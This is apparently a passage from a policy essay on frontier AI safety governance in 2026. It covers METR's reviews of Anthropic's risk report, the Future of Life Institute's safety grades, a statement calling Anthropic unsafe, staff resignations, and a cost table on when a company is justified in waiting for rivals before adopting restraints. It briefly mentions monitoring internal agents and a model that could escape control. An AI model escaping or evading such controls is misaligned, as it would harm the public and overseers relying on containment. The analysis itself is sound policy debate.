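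This result is much less reassuring than "METR agrees that risk is low". Reassurance based on weak capabilities stops being valid as the models improve, and Anthropic's are improving quickly. The withheld examples are also a problem, because someone who read only the public version would have been too confident.

A second review, based on far more access, followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company and a well-informed outsider can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed the company's threshold, even when they have much the same evidence. Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold controls the commitments that depend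 on it, and at present Anthropic makes that decision.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies' practices in areas such as risk assessment, technical research and governance. The institute is a nonprofit that organised a well-known call for a pause in 2023, so it isn't a neutral party, but outside experts grade the companies.

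| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Not given here | F |

Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI ranked first on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on military use.

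The letter grades make the gap between the top two developers look more definite than it is. On the usual American scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. The scores reward good documents and processes, which Anthropic is especially good at producing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

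### The November statement and the resignations

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

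Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+. The ranking doesn't contradict the statement, since the best of the nine can still be unsafe and a C+ is weak evidence of safety. But a statement about Anthropic alone doesn't help readers choose between it and its rivals. Some signatories who want faster progress would also presumably object to the rules that could make Anthropic safer.

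Amodei answered the general charge in an essay twelve days later, without naming the statement. He said Anthropic had made many mistakes but maintained that its record supports its strategy of leading the field. He added that if the company no longer believed it could build AI safely, "we would stop", but outsiders cannot check this promise because it depends on what executives believe.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether to keep working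 at Anthropic.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson knew better than almost anyone how those reports were made, so his complaint deserves more weight than most. OpenAI's reply would be more persuasive with an example of a launch the company had slowed down.

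On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urges safety-minded staff to quit. The obvious reply is Amodei's argument for a "race to the top". He says thousands of candidates have come to Anthropic, many because of some responsible practice, and that he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

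If Amodei is right that companies respond to what talented people want, Bengio's appeal could work for the same reason, since departures are at least as noticeable as rejected offers. But the employees who leave first would probably be the ones most willing to object to a bad decision or to tell an embedded evaluator about it. One researcher's resignation may do more good than staying if the public learns something from it. If many safety staff left one developer with no law in place, that developer could easily become more dangerous without slowing down.

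### When waiting for everyone is a good reason

Anthropic's two main defences are in tension. The race to the top depends on other companies following one company's good example, but the February decision assumes that one company's restraint achieves little while the others carry on. Both assumptions can hold, but for different practices. Rivals will copy a bioweapons filter or a system card, which costs them little and pleases customers, but they have no commercial reason to copy a pause.

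Mowshowitz thinks the first defence is inadequate even where it works. In his view, Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, which pushes others to race on both capabilities and safety, and even its best safety practices are far too weak.

The second defence, "we will if everyone must", describes a real coordination problem when following a rule alone costs a developer much more, and does much less good, than following it together with its rivals. For example, a two-month delay might cost a developer $1 billion if its rivals also delay, but $8 billion if they don't, because customers would switch. The developer might value the reduction in risk at $3 billion if everyone delays, but at only $500 million if it delays alone, since its rivals' models would be just as dangerous. It would then lose a net $7.5 billion by delaying alone, but gain a net $2 billion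 under a law that binds everyone. Such a company can be sincere both in refusing to go first and in asking for the law.

If reporting incidents costs a company $2 million a year and informs the public about its accidents whether or not other companies report theirs, the company has no reason to wait for them.

| Rule | Does it help if one company follows it? | Does it cost much more to follow alone? | Is waiting for the others justified? |
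|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and publish risk reports | Yes | No | No |
| Protect staff who raise concerns | Yes | No | No |
| Let evaluators publish what they find | Yes | Somewhat, if rivals learn research secrets | Only for those secrets |
| Contain and monitor internal agents | Yes | Somewhat, because it slows research | Rarely |
| Filter out dangerous requests | Less, if a rival's equally capable model has no filter | Somewhat | Sometimes |
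| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Stop training for a year | Little, if close rivals continue | Yes | Yes, unless the company's own next model is the main danger |

The exception in the last row is important. If a company believes its next model could escape control and cause a catastrophe, a competitor's equally reckless plan doesn't make the company's own plan any safer. The collective action defence is strongest for dangers that rivals would create anyway, but Anthropic's case for pacing relies heavily on a danger that each developer creates by itself.

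A company's conduct can show whether its advocacy is sincere. A sincere company already follows the rules in the top rows of the table, which it has no excuse to delay. Anthropic mostly follows them, except that its redactions are too broad. OpenAI follows them less, since its limits on what assessors may see and publish cover much more than trade secrets.

A company willing to accept limits if its rivals did would say in advance which competitors have to accept a limit, what the limit is, and who decides whether they have complied. OpenAI's framework is fairly precise about when the company may relax its safeguards because of a rival. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been as precise about when it would tighten them because rivals had agreed to do the same. A company could deposit such an offer with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to take effect once the others had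 made matching ones. The arrangement might still need help with antitrust law, but the offer would not bind the company unless the others accepted.

A company's actions when a rule is close to becoming law are the hardest evidence to fake. Anthropic's record on this is poor, because its October draft bill fell short of its published framework. Its public position has since improved, and Amodei now says a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability. Lobbyists are using the coordination problem as an excuse if they ask for a longer phase-in, a narrower definition or another exemption each time a bill advances.

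The leading developer has less excuse than its followers for not delaying, because it can wait a while without falling behind. If Anthropic starts its postponed run in January, it could publish what it fixed in the meantime, let METR confirm the dates, and say how large it thought its lead was. Outsiders could then judge whether it had delayed until its lead was gone, as its own policy requires when it can't show that the risk is contained.
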